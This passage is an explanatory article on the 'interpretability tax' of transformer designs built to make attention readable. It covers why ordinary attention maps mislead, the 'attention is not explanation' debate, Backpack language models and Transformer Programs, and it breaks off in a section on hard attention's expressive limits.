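# The interpretability tax of architectures built to make attention readable

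## Why attention weights in an ordinary transformer do not show which words mattered

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly letting each position gather information from other positions. Almost every large language model is one. The gathering step, called attention, gives each position a set of weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and determine how much it takes from each of the others. In an ordinary transformer, these weights are a poor record of which words the model used, although they look like one when drawn as a heat map over a sentence. Several research groups have therefore redesigned the network so that readers could trust the heat map. The interpretability tax is the tendency of these designs to predict text less well, need more parameters, train less easily or handle fewer tasks.

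### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at the token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, layer *l* updates the stream *z* at position *t* by

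zₜˡ = zₜˡ⁻¹ + aₜˡ + mₜˡ

where *a* is the output of an attention layer and *m* the output of a feed-forward layer. Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

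An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query at one position with the key at another, entry by entry, and adding up gives a score for that pair. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights, and the head then averages the value vectors using those weights:

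Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and *d* is the length of a key. The output projection, a further matrix, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives a head two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and output projection determine what information the head moves and how it writes it. An attention map shows only where the information comes from.

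Training pushes the model to give high probability to the actual next token. The standard measure of success is the validation loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token in text outside the training data. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A loss of 3.0 nats means a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about a tenth, so even small differences in loss matter.

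### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

Suppose that in some later layer a position gives 0.7 of its attention to position A and 0.3 to position B. Anyone looking at the map would conclude that word A mattered most. But earlier attention layers have already moved content into position A, so that the vector there is now 20% word A and 80% some third word, C. Position B still holds only word B. The contributions are then:

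| Word | Weight on its position | What actually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

The word with the largest weight contributed least. The word that contributed most has no weight at all.

The 20% in the example is a fairly ordinary share for a position's own token. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured these shares in BERT, an older 12-layer Google model that fills in missing words. For each position, they computed how strongly a small change in each input embedding would change the vector there, and expressed the results as shares. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the end. The example is less typical in giving all the rest to one word, since in BERT the rest mostly comes from many neighbours.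 A position's own token usually remains the largest single contributor, but it was not the largest for 18% of tokens at layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers.

In the same experiments, Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original token from 93% of the final-layer vectors, using a trained linear map and a search for the nearest match. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a vector can keep a recognisable trace of its token while most of its content comes from elsewhere. The next attention head moves that content.

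More recently, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, originally wanted to use attention maps to study how models represent abstraction, such as the link between "dog" and "Labradoodle" in a sentence. Their method assumed that the vector at a position still represents the token that began there, so they tested this across layers. By the middle layers, the alignment between a token's vector and its original embedding had fallen substantially. They then shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. This is perhaps the more worrying finding, because a sensible-looking map is usually offered as evidence that a head does something sensible.

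The paper gives no figures for either result, so it is hard to say how large the effects are, but the first fits the BERT measurements. When Brunner and colleagues looked for the nearest input embedding without training a map first, vectors stayed close to their tokens up to about layer 4 and then drifted steadily away. A token's identity seems to survive in a form that takes a trained map to decode, which is little help to a person reading a heat map.

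*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes attention rollout, which extends the calculation in the example above to the whole network by multiplying together the attention matrices of successive layers. Rollout would give the right answer for that example, and in comparisons it tracks model predictions better than raw attention does. But it assumes that attention weights are the proportions in which vectors mix, which is not true in real networks.

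### Size, transformation and compensation

The first problem with that assumption is that value vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. To check how much this matters in BERT, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the head's output as a sum of terms αf(x) and measured the length of each term. Here α is the attention weight and f(x) is the input vector after the value and output matrices have been applied to it.

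The clearest case in Kobayashi and colleagues' study was the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Earlier studies had found that separators draw very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors and less to contribute. Attention heads apparently put weight on separators when nothing relevant is available. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). BERT therefore discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of attention weights does not show.

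Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector corrects for size, and Elhage and colleagues use that correction in their diagrams. The corrected weights still measure the contribution of positions rather than words. They also don't account for direction, so they don't show when two long vectors cancel because they point opposite ways.

Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many attention maps can give the same output if the input has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. In BERT, those vectors have 64 dimensions, so the input needs at least 66 tokens. There are then more weights than dimensions for them to act on, so some changes to the weights cancel out exactly, even with every weight kept positive and the total at 1. How far the weights can move varies, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token leaves little room. But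 when the researchers removed the part of BERT's attention that has no effect on the output, the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared.

The feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters according to Elhage and colleagues, also make it hard to separate each word's contribution, because they are non-linear. If everything were linear, the contributions of words A, B and C would add, and one could ask for the share of each. But suppose a neuron fires only when information from both "not" and "good" has reached its position. There is no single answer to how much of the result is due to "not", and the next attention layer takes that result as part of its input.

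Mixing also affects the weights themselves, since queries and keys are computed from the same mixed stream. Elhage and colleagues describe an example in small models that contain only attention layers. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier and the text has again reached "Mr", the head attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability. It can find "Dursley" only because a head in the previous layer has written into that position that the token before it was "Mr". The induction head's attention map shows that it attended to "Dursley", but the earlier "Mr" may receive no weight in the map, even though the head's choice depended on it.

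Finally, later layers can compensate for changes to earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter language model prompts that required it to recall a fact. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, while late feed-forward layers that had been counting against it did so less. These changes only partly made up for the replaced output. The effect also appeared in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been the obvious cause. Later work, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises, traces some of the effect to the rescaling of the residual stream before it is read and some to a small number of neurons.

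Compensation by other parts of the model makes an attention map hard to check, because the natural check is to remove a head and see what changes. In most layers of the model, a layer's direct contribution to the answer did not match the effect of removing it. A head might carry exactly the information its map suggests and still look unimportant when removed.

Average attention maps can look nearly the same when a model behaves in opposite ways. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a small experiment, tested instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where the pull toward the forbidden word was strongest, attention on that word averaged 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention on "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over many heads, so they could hide differences in a few decisive heads.

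### The dispute over attention as explanation

Much of this was unknown, or at least unmeasured, when the argument about attention maps began. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested an older, recurrent kind of network, which reads text word by word in both directions and has a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a very different set of weights should give a different prediction.

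Attention weights did not consistently match other measures of importance, and changing them did not consistently change the prediction. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one negative review, the original attention map highlighted "waste", but a constructed map that highlighted "was" left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. The researchers could often find such alternatives that were nearly as different from the original as is mathematically possible. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in medical notes, where a few telltale words determine the answer and moving attention away from them did change the output.

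Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the weak correlations but not the constructed maps, because Jain and Wallace had altered a finished model's attention weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

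They also ran their own tests. With every weight fixed to the same value, a classifier of news articles scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so that task was a poor test of attention. Next they trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original predictions while producing different attention maps. This worked, but the maps could not move as far from the originals as the hand-constructed ones without making the imitation less accurate. Finally, they used each map as fixed word weights in a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original maps and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On diabetes, it scored 0.753 and 0.503, though there was no difference on a second medical task. Learned attention evidently does contain information about which words are relevant.

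Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a human reader, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model did. That seems right, and it leaves more of the original criticism intact than their paper's title suggests. They agreed that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on attention.

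The most useful result of the exchange for redesigning transformers came when Jain and Wallace repeated their correlation test on a network that processed each word separately before attention. The correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and also rose on every other task. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the correlation, because it lets all words influence each hidden vector while the attention map labels that vector with a single word. Those networks had one attention layer, whereas GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, has 96, and each one further mixes information that the layers below have already mixed.

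*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later took up the question theoretically for transformers themselves. It studies bounded Dyck grammars, which are strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]", with a limit on how deep the nesting goes. The textbook way to process them is to keep a stack of open brackets, so one would hope to see attention on the last bracket still open. The paper considers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Such a model can predict optimally at any length only if the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel, because a completed pair has no bearing on what comes next. The paper calls this the balance condition. Under mild assumptions, it is also sufficient for a suitably constructed model to predict optimally.

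Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight and so contains no information about the brackets. Nearly optimal models satisfy an approximate version of the condition.

Trained models mostly do not end up with the stack-like pattern. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. The average squared distance between two models' attention maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. These are toy networks with one head per layer, so the result does not prove that every map in a large model is arbitrary, but it does show that good performance is not evidence for a particular reading of the map. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied a clean code for bracket type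 and depth, the variation in one such set-up dropped to 0.24. Controlling what enters an attention layer can apparently make its map more stable, although other clean codes and learning rates still led to visibly different patterns.

### What a readable map would require

An attention map can be read as influence between tokens if three conditions hold:

1. The content at a position belongs to the token at that position.
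2. The head moves that content in a known way, so that one can account for the size and direction of what arrives.
3. One can compute the effect of what arrives on the output.

Mixing breaks the first condition, variable value vectors complicate the second, and feed-forward layers and compensation undermine the third. All three conditions hold in a transformer that Elhage and colleagues analysed, which has one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Each head reads plain token embeddings, multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds the result directly to the output scores. A table can therefore list the effect of attending to any token, though it needs about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Such a model is readable partly because it can do less. For example, it cannot form the induction heads described above, which need a second attention layer.

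Less extreme designs gain faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually caused the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a strict yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. Testing faithfulness requires intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the basic logic: removing what the explanation marks as important should change the output a great deal, and removing the rest should change it little. In the worked example, a faithful map would predict that deleting word C does the most damage. The test is weak when components are redundant, because removing one of two duplicates changes nothing even though removing both changes a lot. A design can also pass the test for how information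 moves between tokens while much of its other computation remains unexplained.

What a design gives up is the interpretability tax: whatever a model loses in capability or efficiency because its builders made it readable, compared with an ordinary model that had the same resources. Kadem and Zheng regard reduced capability as the usual price of models that are interpretable by construction, though not an inevitable one. It comes in several forms:

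- **Loss.** The model predicts unseen text less well at the same size and with the same training data.
- **Parameters.** It matches an ordinary model's loss but needs more weights, and therefore more memory, to do so.
- **Training compute.** It needs more computation to reach the same loss. With enough data on how loss falls as training grows, one can convert a gap in loss into this form.
- **Stability.** Training fails more often or needs special techniques, for instance because a choice between discrete options gives the usual optimisation methods no gradient to follow.
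- **Tasks out of reach.** No amount of training gets the design to do something that an ordinary transformer learns.

A design can trade one form of interpretability tax for another. If its builders add parameters until its loss matches that of a smaller ordinary model, the losses will show no tax, even though the larger model uses more memory and computation. A reported tax therefore means little unless we know which ordinary model served as the comparison and whether it had the same number of parameters, data and training budget.

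## Backpack language models, which predict from fixed word vectors

A transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers is easy to read but predicts poorly. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) kept the readable last step of such a model and used a full transformer to compute the attention weights. Their model, the Backpack, predicts the next word from a weighted sum of vectors that belong to individual words and stay the same in every sentence. Context can affect the prediction only through the attention weights.

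### From sense vectors to a prediction

Each token in the vocabulary has *k* vectors, called sense vectors, and *k* is 16 in most of the models. A small feed-forward network computes them from the token's embedding alone, so "bank" has the same sense vectors whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. This shared network needs 46 million parameters, whereas storing all the vectors separately for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about 620 million.

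The weights come from an ordinary transformer that reads the sequence so far. On top of it sits one more attention layer, which has queries and keys but no values. For each of the 16 sense numbers, this layer computes a separate softmax over the words, so the weights for sense 1 are positive and add up to 1 across the sequence, and so do the weights for sense 2, and so on. The model then adds up all the sense vectors of all the words, each multiplied by its weight:

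oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector *l* of the word at position *j*, and α is the weight it gets when the model predicts what follows position *i*. As in an ordinary transformer, one matrix, E, turns the sum into scores, to which the model applies a softmax. Nothing non-linear happens between the sum and the scores, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. Scoring the sum gives the same result as scoring each sense vector separately and adding up the scores:

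Eᵀoᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ (EᵀC(xⱼ)ₗ)

The part in brackets is a fixed list of scores, one for each vocabulary token, which anyone can look up without running the model on a sentence.

Suppose a toy Backpack with two senses per word has read "river bank" and is choosing between "erosion" and "loan":

| Sense vector | Weight | Score for "erosion" | Contribution | Score for "loan" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
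| river, sense 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| river, sense 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| bank, sense 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| bank, sense 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.8 | | 0.3 |

"Erosion" outscores "loan" by 2.5, with 2.3 coming from "river" and 0.2 from "bank". These two contributions account for the whole lead, so no hidden interaction adds to it. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, "river" multiplies the odds of "erosion" over "loan" by about 10 and "bank" multiplies them by about 1.2, for combined odds of about 12 to 1. The split is exact for scores and for the odds between two candidates, but not for a single token's probability, which also depends on the scores of every other token.

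Given the weights, then, a Backpack meets all three conditions for a readable map.

It is not obvious that a Backpack can handle language at all. Critics told Hewitt and colleagues, for instance, that adding up word vectors could not capture negation. They answered that the weighting transformer can recognise a negation and shift weight to suitable sense vectors, if words already in the text supply them. They don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers in general.

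### What the design costs

Hewitt and colleagues trained three Backpacks on about 52 billion tokens of web text. For each, they also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size as the Backpack's weighting network. In the table, the Backpack's figure comes first:

| Pair | Parameters | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy | Wikitext perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
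| Micro | 40M / 30M | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7% / 21.3% | 71.5 / 79.5 | 75.6% / 77.8% |
| Mini | 100M / 70M | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6% / 29.7% | 49.0 / 52.8 | 76.2% / 80.4% |
| Small | 170M / 124M | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5% / 34.9% | 40.9 / 42.2 | 76.3% / 81.9% |

The Backpacks did better on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word when the clue lies far back, and on Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They did worse at every size on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two nearly identical sentences.

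The 170M-parameter Backpack matched a 124M-parameter transformer. Hewitt and colleagues call the extra parameters a tax for the interface that sense vectors provide. But they didn't train a 170M-parameter transformer, which would probably have beaten both, so the study doesn't measure how much prediction quality the Backpack gives up at equal size. The Backpacks also took longer than the transformers to converge, and each forward pass took about 1.4 times as long.

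Backpacks compare less well with transformers as the models get larger. The Backpack's advantage on web text shrinks from 0.09 nats in the smallest pair to 0.04 and then to almost nothing, even though the share of extra parameters stays between a third and a little over two fifths. Its deficit on BLiMP grows from 2.2 points to 5.6, because the transformers improve with size and the Backpacks hardly do. Three pairs are too few to extrapolate from, but if the trend continued, larger Backpacks would fall behind on web text too.

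Backpacks predict much better with several sense vectors per word than with one. In Mini-sized models trained for half the training schedule, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. The usual choice of 16 therefore gives up some accuracy, almost 0.08 nats compared with 64. But 16 senses already mean about 800,000 vectors to inspect across the vocabulary, and 64 would mean 3.2 million.

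### Reading and editing sense vectors

Training does not assign roles to the sense vectors, but many specialise, and the same sense number often has a similar role across words. Sense 12 gives high scores to related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty", while sense 3 gives them to likely next words, such as "cutter" for "pizza". For verbs, sense 14 gives high scores to their objects, such as "bridges" for "build". These roles are not dictionary meanings, and lists of top-scoring words show only a little of what a vector does, because it scores every token in the vocabulary.

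A sense vector never changes with context, so an edit to it applies wherever the word occurs. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns carried a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it raised the score of "she" and lowered that of "he". They measured bias as the probability of the likelier pronoun divided by that of the other, averaged over prompts such as "My CEO said that", so 1 means no bias. Setting sense 10 to zero for these nouns reduced the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning how much of it was removed for each profession reduced the ratio to 2.16. In the ordinary transformer, removing the "he"–"she" direction from the nouns' embeddings reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. This was an easy case, because each prompt contained just one profession and no other clue to gender. The Backpack was also less biased before any edits, which the researchers could not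 explain.

They also steered the topic of generated text by increasing the weights of sense vectors that make words such as "sports" more likely. At the strongest setting, a classifier judged 35.3% of texts to be on topic, compared with 7.4% without steering. A slower, gradient-based method for ordinary transformers reached 37.7%, but its text was much less natural. It scored 0.41 on a measure of resemblance to human writing, where higher is better, compared with 0.83 for the Backpack.

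In the best-known edit, the researchers took each sense vector of the word "MacBook", removed the component that pointed towards "Apple" and added a matching one that pointed towards "HP". The model then wrote fluently about HP's MacBook. The researchers showed only a few samples and did not report a success rate.

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing measurements in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. Their method takes one simple statement, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", and finds about ten sense vectors that get more weight there than in general text. It trains only those vectors and freezes the rest of the model. They tested whether the change carried over to longer, more natural passages while loss on general text rose by no more than a set fraction. Under the strictest limit, 0.001%, the average success rate across six tasks rose by 4.8 percentage points,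 compared with 0.3 for training all the parameters.

The gains varied widely around the average. Balancing pronouns improved by 12.0 points and rare verb forms by 10.6, but capitals improved by only 2.6, from 9.9%. Updating knowledge of people and events improved by only 0.2. Under looser limits, the edits also spilled over more than other methods' edits into cases where they should not apply. This is perhaps because the edits are context-free, so the altered vector makes the same words more likely wherever the network gives it weight.

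A Backpack can also help edit a model that has no sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues took the difference between the edited and original Backpack's log-probabilities and added it to GPT-J's, an ordinary transformer 35 times larger. Under the strictest limit on how much the model could change, this improved editing success by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best method that trained GPT-J directly. Under looser limits, direct training worked better.

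### Exact contributions, unexplained weights

About three quarters of the 170M-parameter Backpack's parameters are in an ordinary transformer that sets the weights on the word vectors. It mixes information between positions as freely as any other transformer, so the opaque part of the model is now the computation of those weights. The table of contributions shows what each word added to the scores, but not why the model gave it that weight.

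In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford course project that Hewitt mentored, Chen and Kim examined how the model chooses between "smile" and "smiles" after "the authors laugh and". The verb should be plural because "authors" is plural, but the largest contribution to the choice came from "the", which is the same in singular and plural sentences. Sense 5 of "the" lowers the scores of plural verbs, and the transformer apparently detects the subject's number and adjusts the weight on this sense accordingly. When Chen and Kim increased the weight themselves, the model leaned towards singular verbs, and when they reduced it, towards plural ones.

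They then kept the words of a sentence fixed and replaced only its weights with those from its singular or plural counterpart. For sentences of this form, plural weights made the model prefer a plural verb after a singular subject in all 20 cases, and singular weights did the reverse in 13 of 20. Other constructions were much less sensitive. In simple sentences such as "the author laughs", plural weights changed the preference in 7 of 20 cases and singular weights in 1 of 20, so the subject's own sense vectors must also carry some of the information.

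A reader who used the contributions to find which word made the verb plural would get the wrong answer, even though every number in them is correct. The attention map of an induction head can mislead in the same way. Chen and Kim point out that finding the word responsible would require analysing the transformer that sets the weights, which the design was meant to avoid. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable and that they believe no architecture is.

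### Chinese, larger models and conversion

English suits Backpacks because many tokens are whole words. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) tested the design on Chinese, where most words span several tokens. A 27M-parameter Backpack had lower perplexity than an 18M-parameter transformer (16.25 against 16.66), but a 134M-parameter Backpack had higher perplexity than a 104M-parameter transformer (9.18 against 8.87). The Backpack's advantage again disappeared with size, although the larger Backpack also had proportionally fewer extra parameters. Training was harder to keep stable, because nothing normalises the weighted sum and a batch of poor text could make the gradients explode.

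Edits also worked less cleanly. Removing one sense from a character in "soldier" cut the pronoun ratio from 58 to 21, but the same edit for "teacher" cut it only from 4.7 to 3.7. Oddly, removing the sense from both characters of a word was less effective than removing it from one. Giving each token its own vector is most useful when the token has a meaning by itself.

The largest Backpacks published so far appear to be those in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026), which have weighting networks of up to 762 million parameters and were adapted from English to other languages. Larger models did better, with perplexity on Indonesian falling from 10.58 for the smallest to 8.18 for the largest. But the scaling test did not include ordinary transformers of matching size, so it cannot show whether the interpretability tax grows with model size. The researchers left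 models with billions of parameters to future work.

Cruz and colleagues also tested whether one sense per word would be enough to explain a prediction. When they kept only each word's strongest sense, the loss on Indonesian rose from 2.88 to 8.58 nats, close to the 10.8 of random guessing. The model had not been trained under that restriction, which probably exaggerates the increase. Still, its predictions evidently depend on blends of many senses. With 16 senses per word, a 100-word passage makes 1,600 contributions to each candidate word's score, so a short list of the largest may omit much of what determines the prediction.

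Training a Backpack from scratch takes a lot of compute, so converting an existing model would help. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried to convert SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 360 million parameters. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. Even when they froze the original network and trained only the new parts, it reached 237. They suggest that a mixture of a few dozen sense vectors carries too little information. In the original model's final layer, 32 directions captured only 84.9% of the variation, and 95% required 287. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that conversion is impossible, because different contexts supply different sense vectors.

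Their alternative leaves the original model intact and adds to its final state a weighted sum of sense vectors, scaled by a learned number that starts at zero. Perplexity stays at 25.1, and the design also worked on two other model families. The sense vectors remain readable and editable, but the original model's final state also feeds directly into the scores. The exact decomposition therefore covers only the added part, and most of the prediction is as opaque as before.

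## Transformer Programs and their successors, which turn attention into discrete code

A Backpack's contributions are exact, but an ordinary transformer still sets the weights on them. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) tried to make the whole network readable, including the weights. They restrict a transformer during training so that a simple procedure can rewrite it as a Python program with the same outputs, which anyone can step through in an ordinary debugger. The method has worked on small problems, but the discrete choices that make the code possible often reduce accuracy even on these.

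Transformer Programs build on RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations each correspond to something a transformer can do. A compiler called Tracr could already turn RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues wanted to do the reverse and turn trained weights into a program. There was no clear way to do that for an arbitrary transformer, so they modified the architecture to make the conversion possible.

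### Named variables and matching rules

A Transformer Program has a disentangled residual stream, in which each component writes to its own coordinates instead of adding to shared ones. This makes the stream a list of named variables. The first two are the token and its position, and every attention head appends another. Each variable takes one of *k* values, where *k* is its cardinality, and the stream stores it as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the current value and 0s elsewhere.

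Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A one-hot gate makes each of these choices, so a finished head never reads a blend of variables. A *k* × *k* table of zeros and ones, called the predicate matrix, then pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. The scores are

S = (xW_Q) P (xW_K)ᵀ

where x is the stream, W_Q and W_K select the query and key variables, and P is the predicate matrix. A score is 1 if the key at one position matches the query at another, and 0 otherwise. The head uses hard attention, which means that it gives all its weight to a single position. If several positions match, it takes the nearest, and if none does, it takes the first token in the sequence. It then copies the value variable from that position, unchanged, into its own new variable.

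Content still moves between positions, so a variable at a position may not describe the token there. But the variable's name identifies the head that wrote it, and a reader can look up that head's rule. Some heads copy a variable from one position, while others count matching positions. The feed-forward layers are also readable because each is a lookup table that takes two variables and returns a third. A linear classifier then adds up a learned score for each variable and picks the answer with the highest total.

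Training is the difficult part, because discrete choices give gradient descent nothing to follow. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a softened version, in which every choice is a mixture of the options. They use a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives option *i* the share

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here zᵢ is a learned score, gᵢ is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls from 3.0 to 0.01 during training. Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get shares of 58% and 42% at the start, and the first gets almost 100% at the end. After training, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice and write out the result as code.

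### An induction head in code

The simplest example in the paper is a two-layer model with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The correct answer is the number that followed that letter earlier, so for "a1b2a" the answer is 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
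| Variable written by the first head | start marker | a | 1 | b | 2 |

The first head uses the position as both query and key, and its predicate matches each position, from position 2 onward, with the one before it. Its value is the token, so it writes the previous token at each position. The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's variable as its key. At position 5 the query is "a", which matches the key at position 2, where the previous token was "a". The head copies the token at position 2, which is "1".

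This is the induction head that Elhage and colleagues found in ordinary transformers. Here, its dependence on the earlier "a" is explicit because the code specifies the first head's output as the key. The model answered every test example correctly.

The learned code differs slightly from what a person would write. In a full-length input, the first head matches the last position with the start marker instead of with its neighbour. This is harmless because the second head never needs that entry, but readers of learned code have to recognise such quirks as irrelevant.

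### How wide the stream becomes

Since nothing overwrites anything else, the stream grows with every head. Counting only the two input variables and the copying heads, its width is

(2 + layers × heads per layer) × cardinality

The induction model has a cardinality of 10, so its stream contains (2 + 2 × 1) × 10 = 40 numbers per position. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, accepts 1,024 tokens and has a stream 768 numbers wide. A Transformer Program of the same shape would need a cardinality of at least 1,024 to tell all the positions apart. Its stream would have 146 × 1,024 = 149,504 numbers, almost 200 times as many as GPT-2's, before adding any variables for feed-forward layers. If one variable also had to distinguish 50,000 tokens, the width would be 146 × 50,000 = 7.3 million.

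The finished program can store each variable as a single integer, so the width is mainly a problem during training, when every variable is a mixture of values. For real text, Friedman and colleagues kept the width manageable by describing each word with several variables with 32 or 64 possible values each. They also limited sentences to 32 or 64 words and the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words. The lookup tables grow faster than the width. A feed-forward layer that reads two variables needs 4,096 entries at a cardinality of 64 and about a million at 1,024.

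### Accuracy on short and longer tasks

Friedman and colleagues tested the design on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of them, including sorting, reversing and checking brackets, the best program for each task got more than 99% of output tokens right. The best scores on the other two were 98.40% on double histogram, which involves counting how many distinct tokens occur equally often, and only 75.69% on Most-Freq, which involves listing the distinct tokens in order of frequency.

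Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on all but the histogram tasks, where the programs probably benefited from having counting built in. When the researchers doubled both the vocabulary size and the maximum length from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but Transformer Programs declined much more. In the hardest setting, they were more than 50 percentage points behind.

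On real text, the result seems to go the other way. In named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations), the program scored 76.1 and an ordinary transformer 70.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall. But the ordinary transformer was small, with three layers and a stream of 128 numbers. Both models started from GloVe word vectors, an older set of pretrained embeddings, and the transformer learned everything else from about 14,000 sentences. Giving each word its most common tag scored 66.2. The program's restrictions may have protected it from overfitting a small dataset.

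Results on text classification were similar. The programs beat ordinary transformers by less than a point on two datasets and trailed them by 0.9 and 3.0 points on the other two. A classifier that ignores word order also beat the ordinary transformer on both datasets where the programs led, so those two datasets don't test attention much. None of these results measures the interpretability tax for a general language model.

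### Limits of the design and failures of training

A program can fail at a task because the design cannot express a solution or because training does not find one. Hard attention reduces what a transformer can express. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that if every head must pick a single position, a transformer that answers in one pass can recognise only patterns that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise. Such circuits cannot decide whether most of a long input consists of ones. Soft attention averages over many positions and can exceed this limit with enough numerical precision.

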